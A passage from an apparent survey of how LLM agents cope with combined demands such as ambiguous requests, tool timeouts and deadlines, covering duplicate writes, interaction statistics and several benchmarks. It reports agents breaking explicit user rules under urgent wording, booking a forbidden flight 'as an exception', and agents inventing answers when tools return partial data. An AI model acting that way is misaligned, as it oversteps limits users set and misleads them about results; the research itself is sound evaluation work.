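These figures come from tasks whose instructions ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%. The request in the running example contains no such reminder. Software can also cause duplicates before the model can check. When Li added a layer that automatically resent failed requests, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

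An agent can reduce the risk by waiting before it checks, but a deadline limits how long it can wait. Li tested this with four models, using a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a variable delay of 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent did everything exactly once, and the average simulated length of an episode.

| Approach | Success, fixed delay (%) | Minutes | Success, variable delay (%) | Minutes |
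|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99 | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | not tested | 84 | 49.9 |
| Service accepts idempotency keys | 91 | 0.9 | 92 | 0.9 |

Waiting works well if the delay is short and the agent knows the longest it can last. With the variable delay, even waiting an hour was not always enough, and an agent with a ten-minute deadline could not have waited that long. The exact success rates depend on the range of delays that Li chose.

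Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the reservation times out at 11:52, and the agent always books a room by the noon deadline if the original request was lost. To do so, it has to send a second request before noon. If the original request is slow instead of lost, the agent sees the same timeout and the same list of free rooms, so it sends a second request then too. When the slow request takes effect, there are two reservations.

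Suppose an agent always finishes within a time *T* of the timeout if the request was lost. It will then create a duplicate whenever the original request takes longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a new entry needs to appear in the service's records. A deadline caps *T*, so an agent with less time will mistake more slow requests for lost ones.

The duplicate may also appear after the deadline. A verifier that checked the booking service only at noon would miss a second reservation that arrived at 12:05. Li's software lets all pending requests finish before it grades an episode.

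The last row of the table shows a better remedy, the idempotency key. The agent attaches this label to a write so that the service carries it out only once, even if it receives the request again. The agent can then retry immediately. In Li's experiments with delayed requests, the 432 retries that reused the original key created no duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. However, the service must accept the key, and in Li's standard set-up only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed protection did so.

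Agents can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

An ambiguous request makes a duplicate message more harmful. If the agent has guessed the wrong team and its message times out, a retry may tell the wrong people twice that their review has moved. The mistake is also harder to correct, because once the user names the right team, the agent has to work out whether the wrong team received zero, one or two messages, and the first may still be on its way.

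### The running example with times

The times in this example are invented to show how these delays add up. The task takes 4 minutes if nothing goes wrong. Asking which review has moved and waiting for the answer adds 5 minutes, and recovering from the timeout adds 4. The deadline, if there is one, is 10 minutes away. The agent handles each step correctly and does one thing at a time.

| Demands present | Minutes needed | Minutes allowed | Result |
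|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | no limit | pass |
| Ambiguous request | 9 | no limit | pass |
| Tool failure | 8 | no limit | pass |
| Deadline | 4 | 10 | pass |
| Ambiguous request and tool failure | 13 | no limit | pass |
| Ambiguous request and deadline | 9 | 10 | pass |
| Tool failure and deadline | 8 | 10 | pass |
| All three | 13 | 10 | fail |

The agent passes every test with one or two of the demands. It fails only when all three occur together, because asking about the ambiguous request and recovering from the tool failure leave it too little time to finish before the deadline.

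The agent can meet the deadline if it works while it waits. It could try to reserve the room, see the timeout, ask the user which review has moved, and work on the reservation for four of the five minutes it waits for a reply. It would then finish in 9 minutes, because the delay from the tool failure would fall within the delay from the ambiguity.

This only works if the agent can reserve the room without knowing the answer. Both reviews are on Thursday, and the new time is 3 pm in either case. If the booking service needs only a room and a time, the agent can go ahead. If the service requires the meeting's name, or if one team has six members and the other thirty, the agent may have to wait for the reply before booking, which would bring the total back to 13 minutes. Booking a room large enough for either team would solve the size problem, but the agent would still have to wait if the service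 requires the name.

Wang and colleagues' model supports asking early when there is other work to do. In their example, each unit of delay, notification to the person and answer carries a penalty of 1, while a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half of the time. If the probability that the records contain the missing detail is between 0.42 and 0.525, an agent with no other work should search first. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately and do that work while the person answers. At a probability of 0.5, asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but lowers the total penalty. The model penalizes every unit of delay and has no deadline, so it supports the order of the steps but not a particular number of minutes.

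The software around the agent may not allow this overlap, so an agent might recognise the chance to repair the booking while it waits but have no way to do so. In Gaia2, a turn ends when the agent replies to the user, and the agent makes one tool call at a time. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that some Time tasks need several actions within a short period, which their software cannot fully express. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both stop working until the same person answers their questions.

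The fixed times also make the pattern look more clear-cut than it would be in practice. Suppose the wait for a reply averages five minutes but varies, so that the chance of still waiting after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/5). With an ambiguous request and a deadline, the agent can wait up to six minutes, and the reply arrives in time in 70% of runs. If a tool also fails, an agent that does one thing at a time can wait only two minutes, and the reply arrives in time in 33% of runs. An agent that works during the wait gets the reply in time in 70% of runs, as before.

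With the same figures, the booking service's timeout can change whether the agent should ask at all. In the earlier calculation, asking a question added 0.3*r* and subtracted 0.15. At *r* = 0.70, the question adds 0.21, so the agent should ask. When the timeout lowers *r* to 0.33, the question adds only 0.10, so the agent should guess, even though the request is just as ambiguous and the user replies just as quickly.

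### Time pressure and skipped checks

Guessing can be reasonable when time is short, but an agent may also skip a check that it had time for. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested whether agents break rules when following them would mean failing the task. They adapted 1,000 scenarios from three existing benchmarks and a set of medical cases, and ran them under low and high pressure. In one scenario, the user must arrive in Tokyo by 9 am, but the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. Under high pressure, the agent checked the trains, found none that arrived in time, and booked a flight "as an exception", but it refused when the urgent wording was removed.

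Jiang and Tang measured the average share of rules that the agent followed at each step. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while the share of goals achieved rose from 0.609 to 0.690. A run could count as achieving its goal even if the agent had broken a rule to do so. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of rules followed fell from 0.692 to 0.468, and the agent also achieved fewer goals under high pressure. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations did not help, as its share of rules followed still fell from 0.709 to 0.529 as pressure rose.

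This evidence concerns urgent language and conflicting rules more than deadlines, because the agents had no actual time limit and some scenarios had no acceptable solution. In the running example, by contrast, an agent can follow every rule and still finish on time if it orders its steps well. Still, the results make it plausible that the words "by noon" could lead an agent to send a message before checking the team, even with minutes to spare.

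In a preliminary experiment closer to ordinary tool failures, Jiang and Tang added temporary errors, incomplete results and small formatting faults to the tool responses in a travel-planning benchmark. In a separate version, they extended the task to more than fifty steps. Each change made agents break more constraints, and compliance with the user's explicit requirements fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. An agent recovering from errors may therefore lose track of what the user asked for. The experiment did not combine faulty tools with a deadline.

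One proposed remedy keeps pressure out of the planning step. One call to the model condenses the user's message and any error reports into a plain summary, and a second call plans from the summary alone. This reduced the drop in rule-following from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. In a task with a real deadline, the summary would also have to keep the time limit while removing the urgency, or the planner would not know when it had to finish.

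An agent that knows the time may still use it poorly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes negotiations between two agents under a strict time limit. Some agents learned the limit only at the start, while others received the remaining time at every turn. Without a clock, an agent may misjudge a deadline that it would otherwise have met. But *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing even when they have timestamps.

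Reasoning too little can hurt a model's performance as much as reasoning too much. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models under time pressure stopped reasoning early and gave wrong answers. It also cites Carlon and colleagues, who found that when models were limited to 512 tokens, low reasoning effort did better than high effort, mostly because the models finished sooner. The second result agrees with Gaia2, where GPT-5's Time score fell as its reasoning effort rose.

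Agents therefore need to choose which steps to shorten. A prompt in *Timely Machine* (2026) tells a model to divide its time between analysis and tools, to check the clock often and to "pivot to efficient heuristics if needed". A rough answer may be better than none when a problem has a single final answer, but when the agent is sending a message it cannot take back, using a quick rule of thumb to decide which team to notify may be worse than missing the deadline. The agent can save time more safely on the wording than on the choice of recipients.

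### When one demand makes another easier

A tool failure can expose a mistake about the request. Suppose the agent has picked the wrong review and its message to that team times out. It opens the team's chat to check whether the message went through and sees that the team confirmed its usual time an hour ago. Without the timeout, it would have had no reason to look. In AppWorld-UL, agents scored higher on impossible requests than on ambiguous ones, which is compatible with this.

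Waiting for an answer can also help with a write that has timed out. If the agent asks the user its question right after the timeout and checks the reservation again when the reply arrives five minutes later, a slow write has had time to take effect. In Li's tests, waiting five minutes before checking led to 99% success with the fixed delay and 67% with the variable one. An agent with no question to ask might check after a few seconds, find no reservation, and book a second room.

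Agents sometimes acted more carefully when they had less information. One of Li's services had no way to list earlier writes, so agents could not check whether a write had gone through. In the episodes where the write had taken effect despite the error, the strongest models asked a human operator 87% of the time and created duplicates 13% of the time. When these models could check, they usually did so themselves and trusted what they saw, and their duplicate rate for writes without a key was about 30%.

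A deadline could cancel this benefit. Li's simulated operator took 15 minutes to answer, longer than the entire running example. The agent would have to choose between making a second reservation and possibly having none.

Safeguards can also backfire. Li tested one that told the model it would check for an earlier write before allowing a retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about delayed requests in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate for them rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard could not detect requests still in transit either. Prompting the models to reflect after every error did not help. Claude Opus 5.5 did everything exactly once in 77% of episodes with or without the prompt, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 74% to 71%. An error is more likely to help if it leads the agent to new evidence, such as the team's own messages, than if it only makes the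 agent reconsider what it has already seen.

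## What tests of one demand at a time can and cannot establish

The main advantage of changing one thing at a time is that the tester can tell what caused a failure. If an agent solves a task but fails it after the tester deletes a detail from the request, the missing detail is the likely cause. If the tester had also broken a tool and set a deadline, it would be much harder to explain the failure or decide what to fix.

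### What a single change can reveal

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues tested ten models this way, using 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents is the set of banking, consulting and legal tasks mentioned earlier, while Toolathlon requires long series of tool calls in realistic software. Each model attempted every task once without a perturbation and once with each of the twelve families of perturbation, which makes 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

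Every model scored lower with perturbations on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. The size of the loss varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 4.4%, although the two are one point apart on a general index of capability. On Toolathlon, the losses ranged from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5 to 55.6% for GLM-5.2. A model's robustness on one benchmark did not reliably predict its robustness on the other.

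Because each run contains a single perturbation, Xu and colleagues could also break the losses down by cause, which they did for five of the models. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures caused the largest losses, but several other families of perturbation came close. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request caused far larger losses than any other family. A developer whose agent does work like Toolathlon's tasks would therefore know to look first at how it handles missing details.

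Small changes sometimes did more harm than large ones. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error. Each figure comes from 19 pairs of runs, with different tasks in the two groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

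To find out why agents failed, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the original. In 27, the model never mentioned a possible problem. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in the last, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

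In one APEX-Agents task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The perturbation deleted 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent instead calculated 4.5 × 466, the price of the acquisition, and reported 2,097 million.

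The audit does not show how often agents notice altered information in general. It covers one model and includes only failures, so it leaves out any run where the model noticed the problem and recovered. Only ten of the 30 audited runs come from APEX-Agents. The drop there was 41 points over 300 runs, so more than a hundred runs must have lost some credit.

Other isolated tests have separated causes that an overall score would mix together. *StressWeb* (2026) tested agents that operate websites. Visual clutter did little harm, failed actions and pop-ups did more, and changes to the usual rules of interaction did the most. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that how agents failed depended more on the type of tool fault than on the model. Agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool refused a request outright, but when it returned partial data, they confidently invented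 an answer in up to 38% of runs.

Knowing the cause of a failure can also lead to a fix. On 30 tasks from *ToolRobustBench* with disguised tool names, adding the familiar names next to the new ones raised GPT-5.4 mini's success from 21 tasks to 30. The same model also solved 21 of another 30 tasks, which had altered user requests. Most of its errors there came from choosing the wrong tool, although they looked like wrong arguments, and prompting it to reason about the arguments didn't help.

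Isolated tests also take far fewer runs than tests of every combination. AgentPerturb's twelve families can form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Running every pair once on 25 tasks would take 1,650 runs per model, and running every group of three would take 5,500. Xu and colleagues needed only 300 to test the families one at a time. Some combinations would also make no sense, such as deleting a detail and falsifying it in the same task.

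AgentPerturb has limits even as a test of one demand at a time. Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task once, so passing or failing one task changes a model's score without perturbations by 4 points. Kimi-K3 appears to be the most robust model on APEX-Agents because its score fell only from 40.0 to 39.0, but one lucky or unlucky run could have changed that result. Of the 79 Toolathlon tasks, AgentPerturb includes only the 25 on which all runs finished within the computing budget, and these may be easier or shorter than the rest. The tool perturbations change descriptions and interfaces but do not make tools fail during a run, and deadlines do not vary.

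### From separate results to a combined one

To conclude from isolated tests that an agent can cope with the running example, one would have to argue as follows:

1. The agent can handle an ambiguous request, a tool failure and a deadline when each occurs alone.
2. The effects of these demands combine according to a known rule, under which the agent still succeeds.
3. The agent can therefore handle all three together.

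Isolated tests provide evidence only for the first premise. None of their runs includes two demands, so they cannot show how the effects combine. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave "compound or evolving noise" to future work.

In a typical isolated test of ambiguous requests, the tools work and the agent has plenty of time. A good score shows only that the agent can find out what the user meant under those conditions. If the chat search is down and the user takes five minutes to reply, the agent may not be able to use the same method.

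Support for the second premise has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the demands affect the agent. A misspelled word in the request and a slow calendar might be unrelated, and then it would be reasonable to treat their effects as separate. Treating effects as separate is harder to defend for a question to the user, a failed booking and a noon deadline, because all three affect how the agent can use the same ten minutes.

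Isolated tests could provide better evidence on this point if they recorded time as well as success. In the running example, the agent passes each isolated test, but the ambiguous request adds five minutes and the timeout adds four. Someone who knew those figures, and that the agent does one thing at a time, could predict that it would miss the deadline, but could not predict this from pass rates alone.

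AgentPerturb also reports that when Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a perturbation, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded without one. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase. Those runs count as successes in a test without a tight time limit, but some might have failed with one. Token counts only roughly indicate elapsed time, so testers who care about deadlines should measure time directly.

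### Three predictions from the same scores

Suppose an agent solves all of 100 tasks under normal conditions and 90 of them under each of three demands applied separately, and that repeating a run always gives the same result. Three common ways of combining these scores give different predictions of how many tasks the agent will solve under all three demands together.

| Rule | Assumption about the failures | Tasks that fail at least one isolated test | Predicted success (%) |
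|---|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | Each demand defeats a different ten tasks | 30 | 70 |
| Multiply the success rates | The failures are statistically independent | about 27 | 72.9 |
| Complete overlap | Every demand defeats the same ten tasks | 10 | 90 |

These rules differ only in how much the failures overlap. All are based on the assumption that a task fails under the combined demands if and only if it fails under at least one of them alone. A combined score of 90% instead of 70% could therefore reflect more overlap, even if the demands don't affect one another.

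Overlap between the failures in the isolated tests cannot explain a combined score below 70%. At most 30 tasks can fail in the isolated tests, so if more than 30 fail in the combined test, some of those tasks must have passed every isolated test. For example, a combined score of 60% would mean that 40 tasks fail, at least ten of them only when demands occur together.

A combined score above 70% does not show whether the agent failed any tasks only when the demands were combined. If it scores 80%, it may have also failed each of the 20 failed tasks in at least one isolated test. Or it may have failed the same ten tasks in every isolated test and another ten only in combination. The four overall scores would be the same in both cases.

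Testers can distinguish these cases by recording the results for each task. Suppose an agent failed 18 of 100 tasks in at least one isolated test. If the demands do not affect one another, the combined score should be 82%. If it is 75%, the agent failed at least seven tasks only when the demands were combined. This comparison requires no extra runs, as long as every test uses the same tasks.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest the overlap is usually partial. For each pair of perturbation families, they compared which tasks' scores fell most, after adjusting for the model and its score without perturbations. The average correlation was 0.45 for two changes to the same source of information and 0.39 for changes that differed in both source and type. A correlation of 0 would mean the losses were unrelated, and 1 that they ranked the tasks identically.

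Partial overlap still leaves a wide range of predictions. With three perturbations that each cause AgentPerturb's average loss of 21.8% on APEX-Agents, a model would keep about 35% of its original score if the losses add, 48% if they are independent, and 78% if they overlap completely. If the true overlap lies between independence and complete overlap, the prediction is uncertain by 30 points. This range also leaves out any failures that occur only in combination.

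The comparison is harder when results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose every task has an independent 90% chance of success under each of the three demands. The expected combined score is then 72.9%, but a test with one run of each of 100 tasks would score below 70% more than one time in five. A score below 70% is therefore proof only when outcomes are repeatable. Otherwise, the score has to be far enough below 70% to rule out bad luck.

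Without a rule for combining the results, the isolated scores set no lower limit on the combined score. If every task had the same timings as the running example, the agent would score 100% in each isolated test and 0% in the combined one. The worst isolated score is not an upper limit either, since one problem can help an agent notice another. In *ToolRobustBench*, models did about 8 points better with a moderately vague request and unstable execution feedback together than with the harder of the two alone. The paper suggests that the combination may simply have been easier to recognise as a problem, so it does not count the improvement as a gain in robustness.

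### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is a combined effect that differs from what the separate effects predict under a stated rule. The choice of rule can therefore affect whether there is an interaction and in which direction. Epidemiologists have debated this for decades because they often want to know whether two causes of a disease are worse together.

Whether two factors combined do more harm than expected can depend on how the expected harm is calculated. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example with lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those with only asbestos exposure, and 4.50% for those with both. Adding the two increases in risk predicts 1.51% for people with both exposures, about a third of the actual figure. Multiplying the relative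 risks predicts about 5.8%, which is higher than the actual figure.

VanderWeele and Knol point out that whenever two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Learning that two demands "interact" is therefore informative only if one also knows what the tester expected.

Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, argue that the right scale cannot be determined from the data. They recommend calculating both and reporting any disagreement. VanderWeele and Knol favour the additive scale for deciding where help would do the most good, since it measures extra cases instead of ratios. The same reasoning applies to agents, since a company that can make its booking tool more reliable for only some requests would want to know where the change would prevent the most failures.

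*ToolRobustBench* shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It tested seven models with five pairs of perturbations and found that success with both perturbations was usually lower than with the harder one alone. The paper calls this a "negative interaction", so its standard of comparison is complete overlap. But combined success would also fall below that standard if the two perturbations caused failures on different tasks.

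The paper's averages can be used to compare the other rules. Success was 97.9% without perturbations. With moderate perturbations, it was 62.1% for the harder perturbation alone, 88.7% (by calculation) for the easier one alone, and 44.8% for the pairs. Multiplying predicts roughly 56% for the pairs and adding predicts 53%. The observed score is lower than both, so the result does not depend on which rule is used.

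With severe perturbations, whether pairs do worse than expected depends on how the expected score is calculated. The pairs had a success rate of 20.0%. This is below the 29.2% expected under complete overlap, which is the rate for the harder perturbation alone. It is close to the roughly 22% predicted by multiplication and well above the 4% or so predicted by addition. These predictions are approximate because they use averages over different models and pairs, but the differences between them are large.

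Adding the losses can also predict an impossible score when they are large. If each of two demands alone reduces success from 100% to 40%, adding the losses predicts −20% for the two together. The combination could then never do worse than predicted, because success cannot fall below zero.

### A worked example from medical conversations

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested how well language models diagnose patients who are difficult in one or two ways. The model acting as the doctor holds a medical conversation but calls no applications, changes no records and has no deadline. The results therefore cannot show how large an interaction between demands to expect in a booking task, but they are detailed enough to illustrate how to calculate one.

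Luo and colleagues tested five models as doctors on 85 medical cases. Another model played the patient, following a script for each case. The patient cooperated in one version of each case, had one difficult behaviour in ten, and had two in six. Testing every model on every version produced 7,225 conversations. The doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis.

To find out whether two behaviours interact, Luo and colleagues calculated an observed-to-expected ratio:

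O/E = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second).

This is the observed accuracy divided by the accuracy predicted by multiplication. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was correct, and a lower ratio means accuracy under the combination was lower than predicted. Luo and colleagues call a ratio below 1 "super-additive" and a ratio near 1 "additive", but these terms are confusing because the formula multiplies.

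For example, average accuracy was 78.8% with a cooperative patient, 56.5% when the patient fabricated symptoms and 68.9% when the patient withheld information. If the two effects multiplied, accuracy with a patient who does both would be 56.5 × 68.9 / 78.8, or about 49.4%. The observed accuracy was 40.2%, which is 0.81 times that figure.

The table compares the observed accuracy for all six pairs with the accuracy predicted by multiplication and by addition. Each ratio is the average of the five models' separate ratios, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the averages in the table.

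| Patient's behaviours | Observed accuracy (%) | Predicted by multiplying (%) | Predicted by adding (%) | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 0.81 |
| Fabricating and speaking incoherently | 40.9 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 0.70 |
| Fabricating and denying | 37.4 | 49.1 | 46.1 | 0.78 |
| Withholding and dominating | 67.3 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 1.09 |
| Withholding and speaking incoherently | 69.2 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 0.97 |
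| Withholding and denying | 60.0 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 0.99 |

On average, models did clearly worse than either rule predicted on all three pairs with fabrication, and close to the predictions or better on the pairs without it. But results varied by model. For fabricating and withholding, the ratio was about 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 1.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini did slightly better than multiplication predicts. Luo and colleagues describe the ratios for pairs with fabrication as consistently below 1, but their own accuracy figures put Gemini's above 1 for this pair.

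The direction of the interaction also depends on whether one multiplies success rates or failure rates. For fabricating and withholding, the failure rates were 21.2% with neither behaviour, 43.5% and 31.1% with one, and 59.8% with both. Multiplying the relative increases in failure predicts about 64%, so failures with both behaviours were slightly less frequent than expected. Adding the changes instead gives the same result for successes and failures.

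### Cases that failed only in combination

One of Luo and colleagues' cases shows how an interaction can arise. The patient has a harmless form of vertigo that comes on when he moves his head and lasts about three minutes. All five models diagnosed it correctly when he cooperated, when he only fabricated information, and when he only withheld it. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to the brain.

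When the patient only fabricated, he first claimed that the episode had lasted 10 to 15 minutes, but gave the true duration when questioned further. When he also withheld information, he no longer corrected the claim, and it went unchallenged. The fifth model reached the right diagnosis by asking whether the vertigo had started when he changed the position of his head.

To count how often this pattern occurred, Luo and colleagues took the cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone. When both behaviours were present, the model failed 35% to 44% of these cases in the three pairs of behaviours that included fabrication, and 11% to 16% in the other pairs.

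Some of these failures are probably chance. Each model had only one conversation for each version of a case, so a case could pass three versions and fail the fourth even if the behaviours did not interact. The 11% to 16% for pairs with ratios near 1 roughly indicates how often this happens. Subtracting it from the other figures would not remove all the chance failures, because fabrication alone made the models fail almost half the time, and more of the cases that passed with it may have passed by luck. Repeating the conversations with fabrication alone would show how many of the cases that passed the first time fail the second, with no other behaviour added.

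The overall scores do not have this selection problem because they count every case, not just those that passed earlier. Adding withholding to fabrication lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 40.2%. The combined accuracy was 6.4 points lower than the sum of their separate effects would imply. If outcomes were repeatable and a difficult behaviour never helped the doctor, at least 6.4% of the conversations would have to involve a failure that occurs only with both behaviours. This is the same argument as for the 70% line above, adjusted for the failures that occur even with a cooperative patient.

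The assumption that a difficult behaviour never helps is questionable, though. Average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.2% when the patient spoke incoherently, perhaps because such patients talked more and revealed more information. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) offers a formula that allows for helpful effects but assumes two separate causes never take effect at the same instant. Applied to the average scores, the formula puts the lower limit on failures that need both behaviours at zero for fabricating and withholding, and at about 11% for fabricating and speaking incoherently. The evidence for such failures is therefore stronger for the second pair.

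That pair is also the clearest evidence against relying on isolated tests. Incoherent speech alone did no measurable harm, so a tester might reasonably have dropped it from further study. But when the patient was already fabricating symptoms, adding incoherent speech lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%, and DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 54.1% to 28.2%.

Luo and colleagues combined only the most severe form of each behaviour, arguing that the moderate forms had almost no effect alone and so could not reveal an interaction. Their result for incoherent speech undermines that argument. For an agent that works across connected services, the equivalent mistake would be to leave a five-second delay out of a combined test because the agent handles it well when it has no deadline.

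## Tests that combine demands, their results and their design

To find out whether two demands are worse together than apart, a tester needs results on the same tasks with neither demand, with each alone, and with both. *ToolRobustBench* reported averages of this kind for pairs of perturbations. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* went further by running a full grid of conditions.

### Reworded requests and unreliable tools

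Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on twenty tasks, with three wordings of each request and two levels of tool faults. The light rewording used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of constraints. The medium rewording also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details and included corrections partway through. The tools worked normally in half of the conditions, while in the rest each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit, a partial response or stale data.

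Two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, attempted every task twice in each of the six conditions, making 480 runs per model, or 80 per condition. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gupta reports 96.88% success without rewording or faults, and 84.0% with medium rewording and faults together. Medium rewording alone lowered success by 8.8 points. The figures for faults alone conflict. One chart shows a loss of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, or 8.75 on average, but in a separate comparison of fault types, success with the same mixture of faults was 96.25%, a loss of only 0.6 points. The table shows the success rate each figure predicts for rewording and faults together.

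| Loss from faults (points) | Predicted by adding (%) | Predicted by multiplying (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| 0.6 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 |

The agents did better than expected if faults alone are costly, and worse than expected if faults alone are nearly harmless.

The baseline is also uncertain. Gupta gives 96.88% both as the score for the single condition without stress and as the average for the original wording across both fault levels. The figure fits the average, which covers 160 runs, because 155 out of 160 is 96.88%. The single condition has 80 runs, so it can score 96.25% or 97.5%, but nothing in between.

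The counts allow a rough reconstruction of the results for each condition. The 84.0% score for medium rewording with faults is closest to 67 of 80 runs, and the 88.12% average for medium rewording is 141 of 160, which leaves 74 successes in 80 runs without faults. If the 77 successes in the fault-type comparison stand for the original wording with faults, 78 remain for the original wording without them. Faults then reduce successes by one in 80 runs with the original wording and by seven with medium rewording, so the combined loss is 7.5 points larger than the sum of the separate losses. But the standard error of that difference, the typical size of a chance deviation, is about 5.8 points, so these results don't show that combining the two causes an extra loss.

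The 480 runs with Gemini cost 12 cents in total. Four times as many would have cost about 48 cents and halved the standard error.

The test is also weaker because many runs in the condition with faults had none, and the proportion depended on the task. Each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault. In the scheduling tasks, ReAct made 2.1 calls on average when nothing went wrong, and an agent that makes two calls meets no fault in 68% of its runs. In the travel tasks, with 5.4 calls on average, the share is about 35%.

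Even a precise result would have little bearing on the running example, because the rewordings add no ambiguity and the tasks have no deadline. In one of Gupta's scheduling tasks, the agent books a meeting about "Review" in an empty calendar, so there is no second review to confuse it with.

### A game with every stressor switched on

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) combined many more stressors, but in a puzzle game instead of office applications. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. It sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Certain tiles follow rules the agent has to discover. Hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another place. After 100 steps, the agent's actions become less reliable.

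The game has no user or clock, but its energy budget works much like the ten minutes in the running example. Looking further, revealing hidden cells and interacting with tiles all use energy, and moves fail more often when energy is low. An agent that spends energy to resolve its uncertainty may therefore be less able to act on what it learns.

Five models each played 50 random games on every grid size with all the stressors on. The table gives the share of games they won.

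| Model | 6×6 grid (%) | 8×8 grid (%) | 10×10 grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasize that the ranking changes with grid size. Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest and largest grids, but Gemini 3 Flash beats it by 14 points on the middle one. With 50 games per model on each grid, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the reversal may be chance. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro is only one game ahead of the next two models. The sample is large enough to detect bigger differences. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150, so it is clearly the weakest. GPT-5.2's fall from 48% to 26% is more than twice its standard error and is probably real.

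A second experiment used one stressor at a time and varied its strength, with five games at each setting. Results often went up and down as the stressor got stronger, instead of steadily getting worse. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with a moderate amount of false information, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was teleported every ten steps.

Five games per setting are too few to support such a curve. A model with a 60% chance of winning each game, whatever the setting, will still score 40% or less at about a third of the settings and 80% or more at another third. A line through those points will rise and fall even though the stressor has no effect.

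ToolMaze gives some independent support to one of the surprising results, that GPT-5 mini won more often when the largest share of cells was hidden. The model's use of the action that reveals hidden cells also rose, from zero to 2.6 times per game. It may have started to investigate only when the uncertainty became obvious, much as agents in ToolMaze recovered from obvious faults more often than from silent ones.

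The game results cannot show how the stressors interact, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested them only one at a time or all together. They also pooled the games from both experiments and used nine features to predict wins and losses, with about 60% accuracy. Their statistical model gives each feature a fixed weight and has no terms for combinations of features. Since some of the pooled games had one stressor and others had all of them, a feature's weight may also partly reflect which other stressors were present.

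### User noise and tool noise in separate columns

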